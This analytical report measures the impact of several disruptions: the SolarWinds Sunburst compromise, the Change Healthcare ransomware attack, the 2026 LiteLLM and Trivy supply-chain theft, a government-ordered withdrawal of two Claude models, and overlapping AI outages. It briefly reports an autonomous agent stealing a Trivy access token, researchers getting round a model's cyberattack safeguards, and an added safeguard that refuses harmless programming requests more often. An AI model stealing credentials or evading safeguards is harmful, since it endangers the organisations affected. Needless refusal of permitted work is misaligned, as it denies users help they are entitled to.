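NotPetya damaged nearly every system it could get into, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had a way into thousands of organisations but left most of them alone.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers got into the system that turns Orion's source code into the finished product and used it to add malicious code, which investigators named Sunburst, to the updates that customers downloaded. Programmers checking the stored source code would not have found Sunburst, because it was not there. SolarWinds' filings to the US financial regulator, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), date the corrupted updates to between March and June 2020.

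SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers on 13 December 2020 and told the regulator the next day that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a corrupted version (Paganini, 2020, *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*). In a later filing, the company said the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Sunburst (The Record, *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*).

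| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All SolarWinds customers | 300,000 | The Record |
| Orion customers that SolarWinds notified | about 33,000 | Paganini |
| Customers that may have installed the corrupted update | fewer than 18,000 | Paganini |
| Customers hacked through it | fewer than 100 | The Record |

Taking the last two figures at their limits, the attackers went on to hack about one in 180 of the organisations exposed. The share was this small because Sunburst only opened a way in, and the attackers had to decide whether to use it. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and spies have good reason to be selective, since every extra break-in takes work and raises the chance of being noticed.

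The lower count is based partly on records of the internet address lookups that infected copies of Orion made when they tried to contact the attackers. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but said its figure was consistent with US government estimates.

Even if it is correct, the figure of "fewer than 100" understates the damage. It counts each victim as one, regardless of the organisation's size or the value of what the attackers read, although a stolen plan may be worth far more than a stolen mailing list. It also covers only break-ins through Sunburst, so it would miss an organisation that the same attackers entered by another route, perhaps using information taken from a SolarWinds customer.

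In December 2020, the other 17,900 or so organisations could not be sure that the attackers had passed them over, so each had to search its own network for signs of a break-in. If the searches took an average of 40 hours of skilled work each, an illustrative figure, organisations that had not been hacked would have spent more than 700,000 hours on them.

At least five months passed between the last corrupted update and the warning to customers, but Orion kept working throughout. SolarWinds would therefore count as zero in a measure of person-hours without the service. A count of the victims of corrupted software also has to separate those who downloaded it from those whose systems were broken into. The same applies to LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models, which attackers corrupted in March 2026.

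### Change Healthcare: 192.7 million people's records

Change Healthcare, which belongs to the large American health insurer UnitedHealth Group, handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. Its software can check that patients are insured when they arrive at a hospital, and later pass on a request to approve treatment, send the bill to the insurer and return the payment. Pharmacies also use it for prescriptions.

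On 21 February 2024 a Russian ransomware group called ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of Change Healthcare's systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that year that the attackers had logged in with stolen credentials through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. The attackers could disrupt hospitals without entering their networks because the hospitals depended on Change's systems. WeLiveSecurity compares the attack with the August 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, in which the intruders got in through one of its IT service providers.

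The Change Healthcare attackers gained access to people's records, and the shutdown interrupted payments and care. There is a precise count for the records but only survey evidence for the interruption.

Change filed its first report with the US health department, HHS, on 19 July 2024, five months after the attack, and gave a placeholder figure of 500 people affected. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* explains that 500 is the smallest number that puts a breach on the department's public list, and that a company can amend its report later. UnitedHealth estimated 190 million in January 2025. The final figure, about 192.7 million, appeared on the list in August 2025, nearly 18 months after the attack, as PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* reports.

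That is more than half the population of the United States, and the largest American healthcare breach up to that time. The share varied by state, and was nearly half in Nebraska, according to the state's attorney general, quoted in HIPAA Journal. A comparison of cyberattacks based on the official entry in the summer of 2024 would have ranked this one among the smallest on the list.

The breach involved the information of 192.7 million people, but the number who came to harm is unknown. American rules presume a breach whenever someone obtains or views health information without permission, unless the organisation can show that a compromise is unlikely. The count can therefore include people who suffered no fraud, blackmail or embarrassment. The risk continues after the computer systems are restored, because a medical history can't be replaced like a stolen card number.

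### Change Healthcare: interrupted payments and care

The shutdown and the data breach affected different but overlapping groups of people. Someone who last saw a doctor in 2022 could be among the 192.7 million people counted in the breach without having noticed the shutdown. It might have mattered much more to a patient who was waiting for an insurer to approve an operation in March 2024.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finance* (2024) reports on a survey sent to every hospital in the country, which received nearly 1,000 replies between 9 and 12 March. Hospitals were still reporting disrupted payments, so the interruption had lasted at least 17 days. When the CrowdStrike update disrupted American hospitals four months later, those whose records interface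 failed were without it for a median of about five hours.

In the survey, 94% of hospitals reported a financial effect and 74% a direct effect on patient care. More than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more (American Hospital Association, 2024). That is roughly 480 hospitals, with a combined effect of at least $480 million a day. The attack disrupted more than half of revenue for a third of respondents.

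Much of this money was late rather than lost, since a hospital can send a bill again once the system works. Adding up the daily figures would therefore overstate what hospitals lost for good. The delay still hurt them because they needed cash for wages and medicines. Some drew on reserves or took out private loans, so part of the final cost was interest and extra paperwork.

The effect on patients is harder to judge. Almost 40% of hospitals said patients had trouble getting care because of delays in insurers' approval procedures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*. The results do not show how many patients were affected at each hospital or how many became sicker while they waited.

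The survey probably overstates how widespread the disruption was, because hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If none of those that didn't reply had problems with patient care, the true share would be about 12% instead of 74%. The real figure is surely much higher than 12%, but the replies alone cannot show how much higher. The association also represents hospitals and was asking the government for support at the time. Its later statement that every hospital was affected, directly or indirectly, goes beyond the survey's findings.

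Change normally handles 15 billion transactions a year, or about 41 million a day, so roughly 700 million would ordinarily have passed through in 17 days. This is an upper limit on the number disrupted in that period, because the attack stopped large parts of the system but not all of it. It can't be converted into a number of patients, because one visit to a doctor can produce an insurance check, a bill and a payment.

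Many of the 192.7 million people did not need a health service during the 17 days, so multiplying the two numbers would give a meaningless total of about 79 billion person-hours.

Hospitals had few good ways round the problem. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 67% of those surveyed found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse, a company that passes claims to insurers. 81% said that their workarounds, which included labour-intensive manual processes, were only somewhat successful, and 11% said that they had failed. Maersk also fell back on manual work, but only for about ten days, while it rebuilt its own computers. The hospitals, whose own computers were working, had to wait for Change to repair its systems.

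While the disruption was still going on, 60% of hospitals surveyed expected to need between two weeks and three months to return to normal after Change was fully working again. If they were right, those hospitals spent at least a month away from normal operations, and some spent more than three months.

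## The LiteLLM compromise, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two corrupted versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI models. The corrupted versions copied passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. The AI models kept working normally.

### A common route to many providers

AI providers' APIs use different formats for requests and answers. LiteLLM translates requests for more than 100 models into the format that OpenAI uses, according to TechRadar (2026). A programmer can then switch a program from one provider's model to another's with little extra work, or set up a fallback for when one provider is down. The research company FutureSearch used LiteLLM to balance quality, speed and cost across many providers, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

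To do this, LiteLLM needs the user's access key for each provider. An access key is a long password that the provider uses to identify which account to charge. A company that spreads its work over five providers to avoid depending on any one of them may therefore depend on LiteLLM to reach all five.

Many organisations run LiteLLM without having chosen it. Programmers download Python packages from a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI), and the installer automatically fetches any other packages these require. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that require LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the corrupted versions. The count excludes packages that require LiteLLM only indirectly, through one of those 2,337. FutureSearch itself received a corrupted version through an add-on for Cursor, a programming tool.

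### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for security weaknesses. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the compromise to late February, when an autonomous software agent stole an access token from the Trivy project. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some of the old access still worked. On 19 March TeamPCP used that access to put credential-stealing code into Trivy. After that, organisations that ran the scanner automatically also ran the attackers' code.

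LiteLLM's maintainers were among them. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes a build system that downloaded Trivy without specifying a version. Every step of the build ran in one environment, where the passwords for publishing new releases were permanently stored, so Trivy could read them. TeamPCP stole these passwords and, according to the maintainers, uploaded its own releases directly to PyPI. As in the SolarWinds attack, the attackers left the source code unchanged.

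Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program used LiteLLM's gateway component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. Both versions collected keys and passwords for cloud accounts, databases and other services.

The attackers made a mistake in version 1.82.8, which kept starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch noticed the problem and traced it with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone on longer. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined both versions, which stopped further downloads. The maintainers released a clean version on 30 March.

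### How long the corrupted versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the corrupted versions were available for about 40 minutes, but advises users to treat anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as suspect. Dholakia and Jaff explain that PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes, and that PyPI and the maintainers had deleted them by 16:00. The longer period is a precaution for deciding which computers to check.

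The 40-minute figure is doubtful, though. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes in its *Incident Report* (2026). It received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes, or at the 46 minutes FutureSearch gives, would have come before anyone had reported a problem.

The number of downloads also supports the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the corrupted versions. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting every version. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, fewer than the downloads counted. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations are of the newest version.

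### Five counts of different things

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* give the largest published figures, which are LiteLLM's ordinary monthly downloads. Machine Herald's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Reaches LiteLLM as Compromised AI Proxy Package* (2026), an AI-written news report, gives an early estimate of the damage. The security company CloudSEK (2026) published the best-known count in August and explained part of it to The Hacker News (2026).

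| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 97 million | downloads of all versions in an ordinary month | *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*; CPO Magazine |
| over 119,000 | downloads of the two corrupted versions | PyPI |
| 500,000 | computing environments, early estimate | Machine Herald |
| about 434,000 | files that the attackers captured in the whole campaign | The Hacker News |
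| over 2,500 | organisations potentially exposed in the whole campaign | CloudSEK |

Monthly downloads are a poor measure of how many people or organisations use LiteLLM. Many downloads come from build pipelines, automated systems that test and package a company's software whenever a programmer changes it. A pipeline may install every package afresh each time, so a team that makes 40 changes a day could download LiteLLM 40 times. The corrupted versions accounted for only about one in 800 of a month's downloads.

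Downloading a corrupted version did not always lead to theft, since 1.82.7 did nothing on a computer that never used the gateway component. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the first 46 minutes. It argues that the malicious code certainly ran in the 23,142 cases where pip, Python's standard installer, downloaded 1.82.8. Pip starts Python during installation, which was enough to trigger the code in that version. Many of these installations were probably on temporary machines in the same companies' pipelines.

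The early estimate of 500,000 is about four times the number of corrupted downloads. A company can install one download on several machines, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Machine Herald also uses the 500,000 figure for two different things, credential thefts in its headline and environments in its opening summary, although one environment can hold dozens of credentials.

CloudSEK's August report described its 434,000 items as build pipelines, and CPO Magazine repeated that. CloudSEK then told The Hacker News that the figure was a count of captured files and theft events, and that each file represented roughly one run of a job. A pipeline that ran a hundred times during the campaign could therefore be counted a hundred times.

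The count of organisations is more useful but still does not measure victims. CloudSEK matched files to organisations using details such as server names and programmers' email addresses. A match means that a file probably came from an organisation's systems, but not that the file contained a password or that anyone used it. Volkswagen, for example, appears with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets.

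A second security company, Hudson Rock, obtained the captured files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock could tie only 118,829 of 433,909 files (27%) to a company, and that these led to 2,488 company domains. Some of the other files contain working passwords but no clue to their owner, so the list of domains probably misses some organisations. Files can also be matched to the wrong organisation. In one case, a programmer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

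### Most of the exposure began with Trivy

CloudSEK's data covers thefts through LiteLLM, Trivy and another corrupted security tool. SOCRadar examined the dates in 2,188 of the organisations' records. The earliest theft was at 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published a corrupted version of Trivy, and the latest was on the evening of 24 March. The attackers had been collecting credentials for almost five days when LiteLLM's corrupted versions appeared.

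Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 were in the data before 24 March, so their first exposure can't have come through LiteLLM. At most, the other 103 (about 5%) were first exposed through LiteLLM, and some of those may also have been exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM may have exposed some of the 2,085 a second time, so it could have affected more than 103 organisations.

Still, 103 is surprisingly few for 119,000 downloads. The downloads may have come from a few busy pipelines, or from organisations that Trivy had already exposed. The captured files may also contain little of what the LiteLLM versions stole. SOCRadar describes the data as a reconstructed sample, so there is no reliable count of organisations that lost credentials through LiteLLM. Headlines that attribute 2,500 victims to LiteLLM are wrong about both the number and the cause.

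### Confirmed consequences

The clearest known victim of the compromised LiteLLM versions is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor has not confirmed this.

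Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a theft from this one supplier could reveal the plans of several competing AI developers. Unconfirmed reports said it had. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

The European Commission's loss is better documented, but it came through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission had installed a corrupted version of Trivy through its normal updates. Its security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, the same day as the LiteLLM releases, so the two events are easy to confuse.

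The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from the account, which supports the EU's public websites. The data related to as many as 71 users of the web-hosting service: 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and at least 51,992 files from outgoing email, most of them automated notices with little content. A different criminal group, ShinyHunters, published it all on 28 March.

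None of the websites went offline, so users lost no person-hours of service. The number of organisations whose data may have been taken is known fairly well, but CERT-EU was still working through the databases when it reported and gave no total for the people named in them.

The attackers also used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter the code repositories of Checkmarx, another security company, and publish corrupted software from there, according to The Hacker News. Each theft could supply the credentials for the next one. LiteLLM was compromised as part of this chain, and credentials stolen through it could be used in further attacks.

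Quarantining the LiteLLM versions stopped new infections, but the keys that attackers had already copied would keep working until their owners replaced them. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack, and SOCRadar reports that the security company Sophos has confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used them. Companies could see which computers had crashed after CrowdStrike's faulty update, but a company whose key was stolen in March may have no sign of the theft until someone uses the key.

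### A failure of connecting software

The attack spread widely because thousands of organisations trusted the same packages and installed new versions without checking them, both of which are common in software supply chains. TeamPCP's code took credentials automatically wherever it ran, while the SolarWinds attackers were selective about their victims.

CloudSEK argues that attackers will increasingly target AI infrastructure because programs like LiteLLM hold keys to many other systems. CloudSEK sells a product for monitoring AI infrastructure, and its own data supports the argument only in part. The malicious code took every credential it could find on a computer, so a corrupted package unrelated to AI could have done much the same damage, as Trivy did. Only 157 of the organisations in SOCRadar's analysis, about 7%, exposed OpenAI keys, while 321 exposed keys to Amazon's cloud. Most of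 the organisations in the analysis were exposed through Trivy, so the share exposing OpenAI keys could be much higher among LiteLLM's users.

Using several providers protects a company when one of them goes down, but it gave no protection against the LiteLLM compromise, and a company with five providers had five keys to replace instead of one. A second provider is an independent fallback only if the company can reach it without the software that failed.

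Pinning, which means fixing the version of a package, protected people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy with its components included. PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any release less than three days old. This would have blocked both corrupted versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them. A waiting period works best if somebody else finds the fault first. In March, a user's computer crashed, which revealed the attack. If every user had waited three days, researchers would have had to find it by inspecting the package.

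LiteLLM's maintainers responded by separating the steps of their build system and starting to replace permanent publishing passwords with temporary ones. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers compromised the release system again on 21 October 2026. Version 1.107.0 contained code that stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling a computer remotely. This time the corrupted version reached the Docker registry as well as PyPI.

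## Two Claude models withdrawn by government order, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Both were working normally. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign. Access returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restriction.

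### Three days on sale

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the version on general sale, blocks requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Apple is one of these partners, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

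Anthropic received the government's letter ordering the suspension at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). About seven hours later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were off. The order also changed two other companies' products within hours. GitHub (2026), which had sold Fable 5 as part of its programming assistant Copilot, removed it from every Copilot product the same day. Fable 5 disappeared from some versions of Microsoft's office assistant, according to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026).

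The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own apps and API the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). GitHub also restored it on 1 July, according to a company post that traeai reproduces. Customers who bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

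News reports put the length of the interruption at between two weeks and 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, uses the shortest figure, which fits only the organisations that regained Mythos 5 early. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order until it was lifted. Fable 5 users were without the model for slightly more than 18 days, about six times as long as they had had access to it.

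### Why an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a single company needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic would need a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as foreigners living in the United States, since American law can treat giving the latter controlled technology as a "deemed export".

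CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order covered a German working in Chicago but not an American working in Berlin, so an internet address or payment card that suggested where someone was would not establish whether the order applied to them. When a request comes through another company's software, Anthropic may not know who typed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need their own controls to establish users' nationality.

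Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. Even so, sorting users by nationality was a real practical problem. When the Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June, it supplied a list of approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's, instead of asking anyone to sort users that way.

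It is also unclear whether export law covers remote access to Claude. Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, but Claude stays on a server and the user receives only its answers. Reddie considers the government's authority over this kind of access unsettled. The uncertainty did not help customers, because Anthropic complied with the order before objecting to it.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

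The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In July a congressional committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

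A senior official gave FOX Business a harsher account, which blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had led to no known harm. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if a weakness like this were enough to have one withdrawn, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that never fail. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but Kessler's answers contained no technical evidence against them, so Anthropic's case is better supported.

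The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Customers trying to judge the risk of another withdrawal face the same difficulty, and they can't learn about a provider's relations with the government from its uptime record.

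As part of the settlement, Anthropic added a safeguard to Fable 5 against the reported weakness. The safeguard also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, which made the restored model slightly less useful for programming. The company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

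### Were hundreds of millions of people affected?

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It did not explain the figure. The figure roughly matches Sensor Tower's estimate of 245 million monthly users for Claude as a whole, reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

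Most of those people could not use Fable 5 in the first place. Anthropic offered it to enterprise customers and paid subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Sensor Tower estimates that 13% of Claude's users pay for a subscription, a figure reported in The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*. This gives a rough number of subscribers exposed to the withdrawal:

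245 million users × 13% who pay ≈ 32 million people

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The 13% comes from data on phone apps, and people who use Claude mainly on the web may pay at a different rate. The estimate also leaves out people who reached Fable 5 through an employer's account or products such as Copilot. Even so, the number of subscribers exposed was probably far below the hundreds of millions Anthropic mentioned.

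Fewer people were affected than exposed, because many subscribers would not have chosen Fable 5 during those 18 days. It counted double against a subscriber's usage allowance, and through the API it cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the older models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June, so most subscribers would have had to pay extra to use it for nearly half of the interruption. Microsoft had also barred its own staff from using Fable 5 in Copilot over concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) has restricted employees from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5* (2026).

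Anthropic has not published how many people used Fable 5 in its first three days. If a quarter of the 32 million would have used it at some point during the interruption, the withdrawal affected 8 million people. That share is a guess, and the true number could easily be a few million higher or lower.

Person-hours are even harder to estimate. The 8 million people affected could still use Claude, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. Multiplying 8 million people by 18 days gives about 3.5 billion hours, which overstates the loss. If the weaker model added an hour of work for each person over the whole period, the loss was 8 million person-hours.

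### Older models as a fallback

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage more than anything else did. Fable 5 already passed requests that its safeguards blocked to one of them, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. After the order, customers had to use Opus 4.8 or another model for everything.

| Users | What they lost | What they could still use | Access returned |
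|---|---|---|---|
| People on Claude's free plan | nothing | the same models as before | not applicable |
| Paying subscribers and API customers | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot customers | Fable 5 | other Claude models in Copilot | 1 July |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | older Claude models | after approval on 26 June |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | Mythos 5 | older Claude models | after controls ended on 30 June |

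Opus 4.8 was probably good enough for ordinary writing and questions. People who wanted a model for the hardest work, such as long programming tasks that it carries out largely alone, had no equal substitute. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the new models had just taken first place in tests of programming, office work and scientific research, so switching to another company's model also meant accepting a weaker one.

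Defenders of computer networks arguably had more to lose, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding weaknesses in software. The loss was limited because the order did not cover Mythos Preview, an earlier version they had been using. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5, but it had been the best tool available to them until that week. There is no public evidence that an attack succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5. Partners outside the approved American group waited longest for access, even though attackers can exploit the same software in any country.

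Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage from the interruption, which covered the last 18 days of June. The company took in $11.6 billion from April to June, up from about $4.7 billion in the previous three months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Revenue might have been higher without the interruption, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

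The fallback worked well partly because the models were so new. Everyone who used Claude on 8 June was managing without Fable 5, and probably few companies had rebuilt their software around it in three days. A year later, the same order would have been much more disruptive. Companies would have adjusted their instructions and tests to the new model and started using it for work the old one could not do, and Anthropic might have retired the old one.

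### An interruption that engineers could not end

In a technical outage, the provider's engineers can usually estimate when they will fix the fault. CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready in 78 minutes, although its customers then needed days to repair their machines. In June, Anthropic had no faulty system to repair. Its engineers helped by building the new safeguard, but they could not restore access until the government agreed. Fable 5 was back within about a day of that agreement, so nearly all of the delay came from waiting for the government's decision.

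Anthropic could not tell customers how long the interruption would last. On 12 June it called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access "as soon as possible", without giving a date. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) on 16 June, expected a settlement within 48 hours, but it took another two weeks. Customers therefore had to choose between waiting and moving to another provider without knowing how long they would be without access. Waiting may be sensible if an interruption lasts two hours, but one of two months justifies moving.

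The government could order models withdrawn again. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could recur.

A second provider is a weaker safeguard against a legal order than against a broken server, because the same government may have power over both providers. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A French company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT in reserve would have had two suppliers with separate software, both subject to American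 law. Linthicum thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Another option is an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own computers. As Reddie notes, governments cannot practically contain such a model once its developer has published it, so a company with a copy could keep using it even if the developer had to withdraw it.

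## The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026

People who lost Claude Fable 5 in June could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within the same few hours, so for part of that time the obvious substitutes for each were failing too. Outages at a single AI company are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to fail at once.

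### The order of events

Claude's errors began at 13:23 UTC (6:23 am in California and 9:23 am in New York). Grok went down seven minutes later, and ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, went down more than an hour after that. The times below come from the companies, as reported by WIRED and, for the last row, by Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

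| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Length | What users met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | more errors than usual on several models |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | 3 h 35 min | outage on the web, in apps and through the API |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 | 34 min | no access for some users |
| ChatGPT and Codex, later errors | after 15:17 | 16:55 | up to 1 h 38 min | more errors than usual |

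Anthropic's status posts, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), describe raised error rates for Claude, so some requests still got answers. At 13:50 Anthropic listed seven affected models, and by 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had raised error rates.

ChatGPT's failure was shorter, but IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that users got "page not found" errors and could not log in. OpenAI posted its first notice at 14:58, a quarter of an hour after the fault began, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI applied a fix at 15:17, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a second period of errors after that.

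If ChatGPT's outage ended at 15:17, all three services were failing at the same time for 34 minutes, starting at 14:43. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) puts the overlap at 93 minutes. That figure runs from 14:43 until Claude recovered at 16:16, so it includes ChatGPT's later errors as part of the outage.

The programming tool Cursor, which offers models from several providers, also went down and blamed the Grok and Claude outages, according to Schoon's *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*. Cursor's customers could therefore lose work because of a failure at a company where they had no account.

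Many news reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth failure, but the evidence for it was weaker. Users complained about Gemini, but Google did not confirm a general outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's record of cloud incidents. Google did acknowledge a partial fault affecting newly created API keys, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

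### Three separate explanations

SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but did not explain what had failed. It apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them. OpenAI blamed a routing error, a fault in how it directs requests to servers. Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue", which could mean a power cut, a bad setting or something else, and declined to give WIRED more detail.

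International Business Times reports that by the next day, none of the three companies had linked its outage to another's or published a detailed explanation. OpenAI has since marked its incident page "Write-up published".

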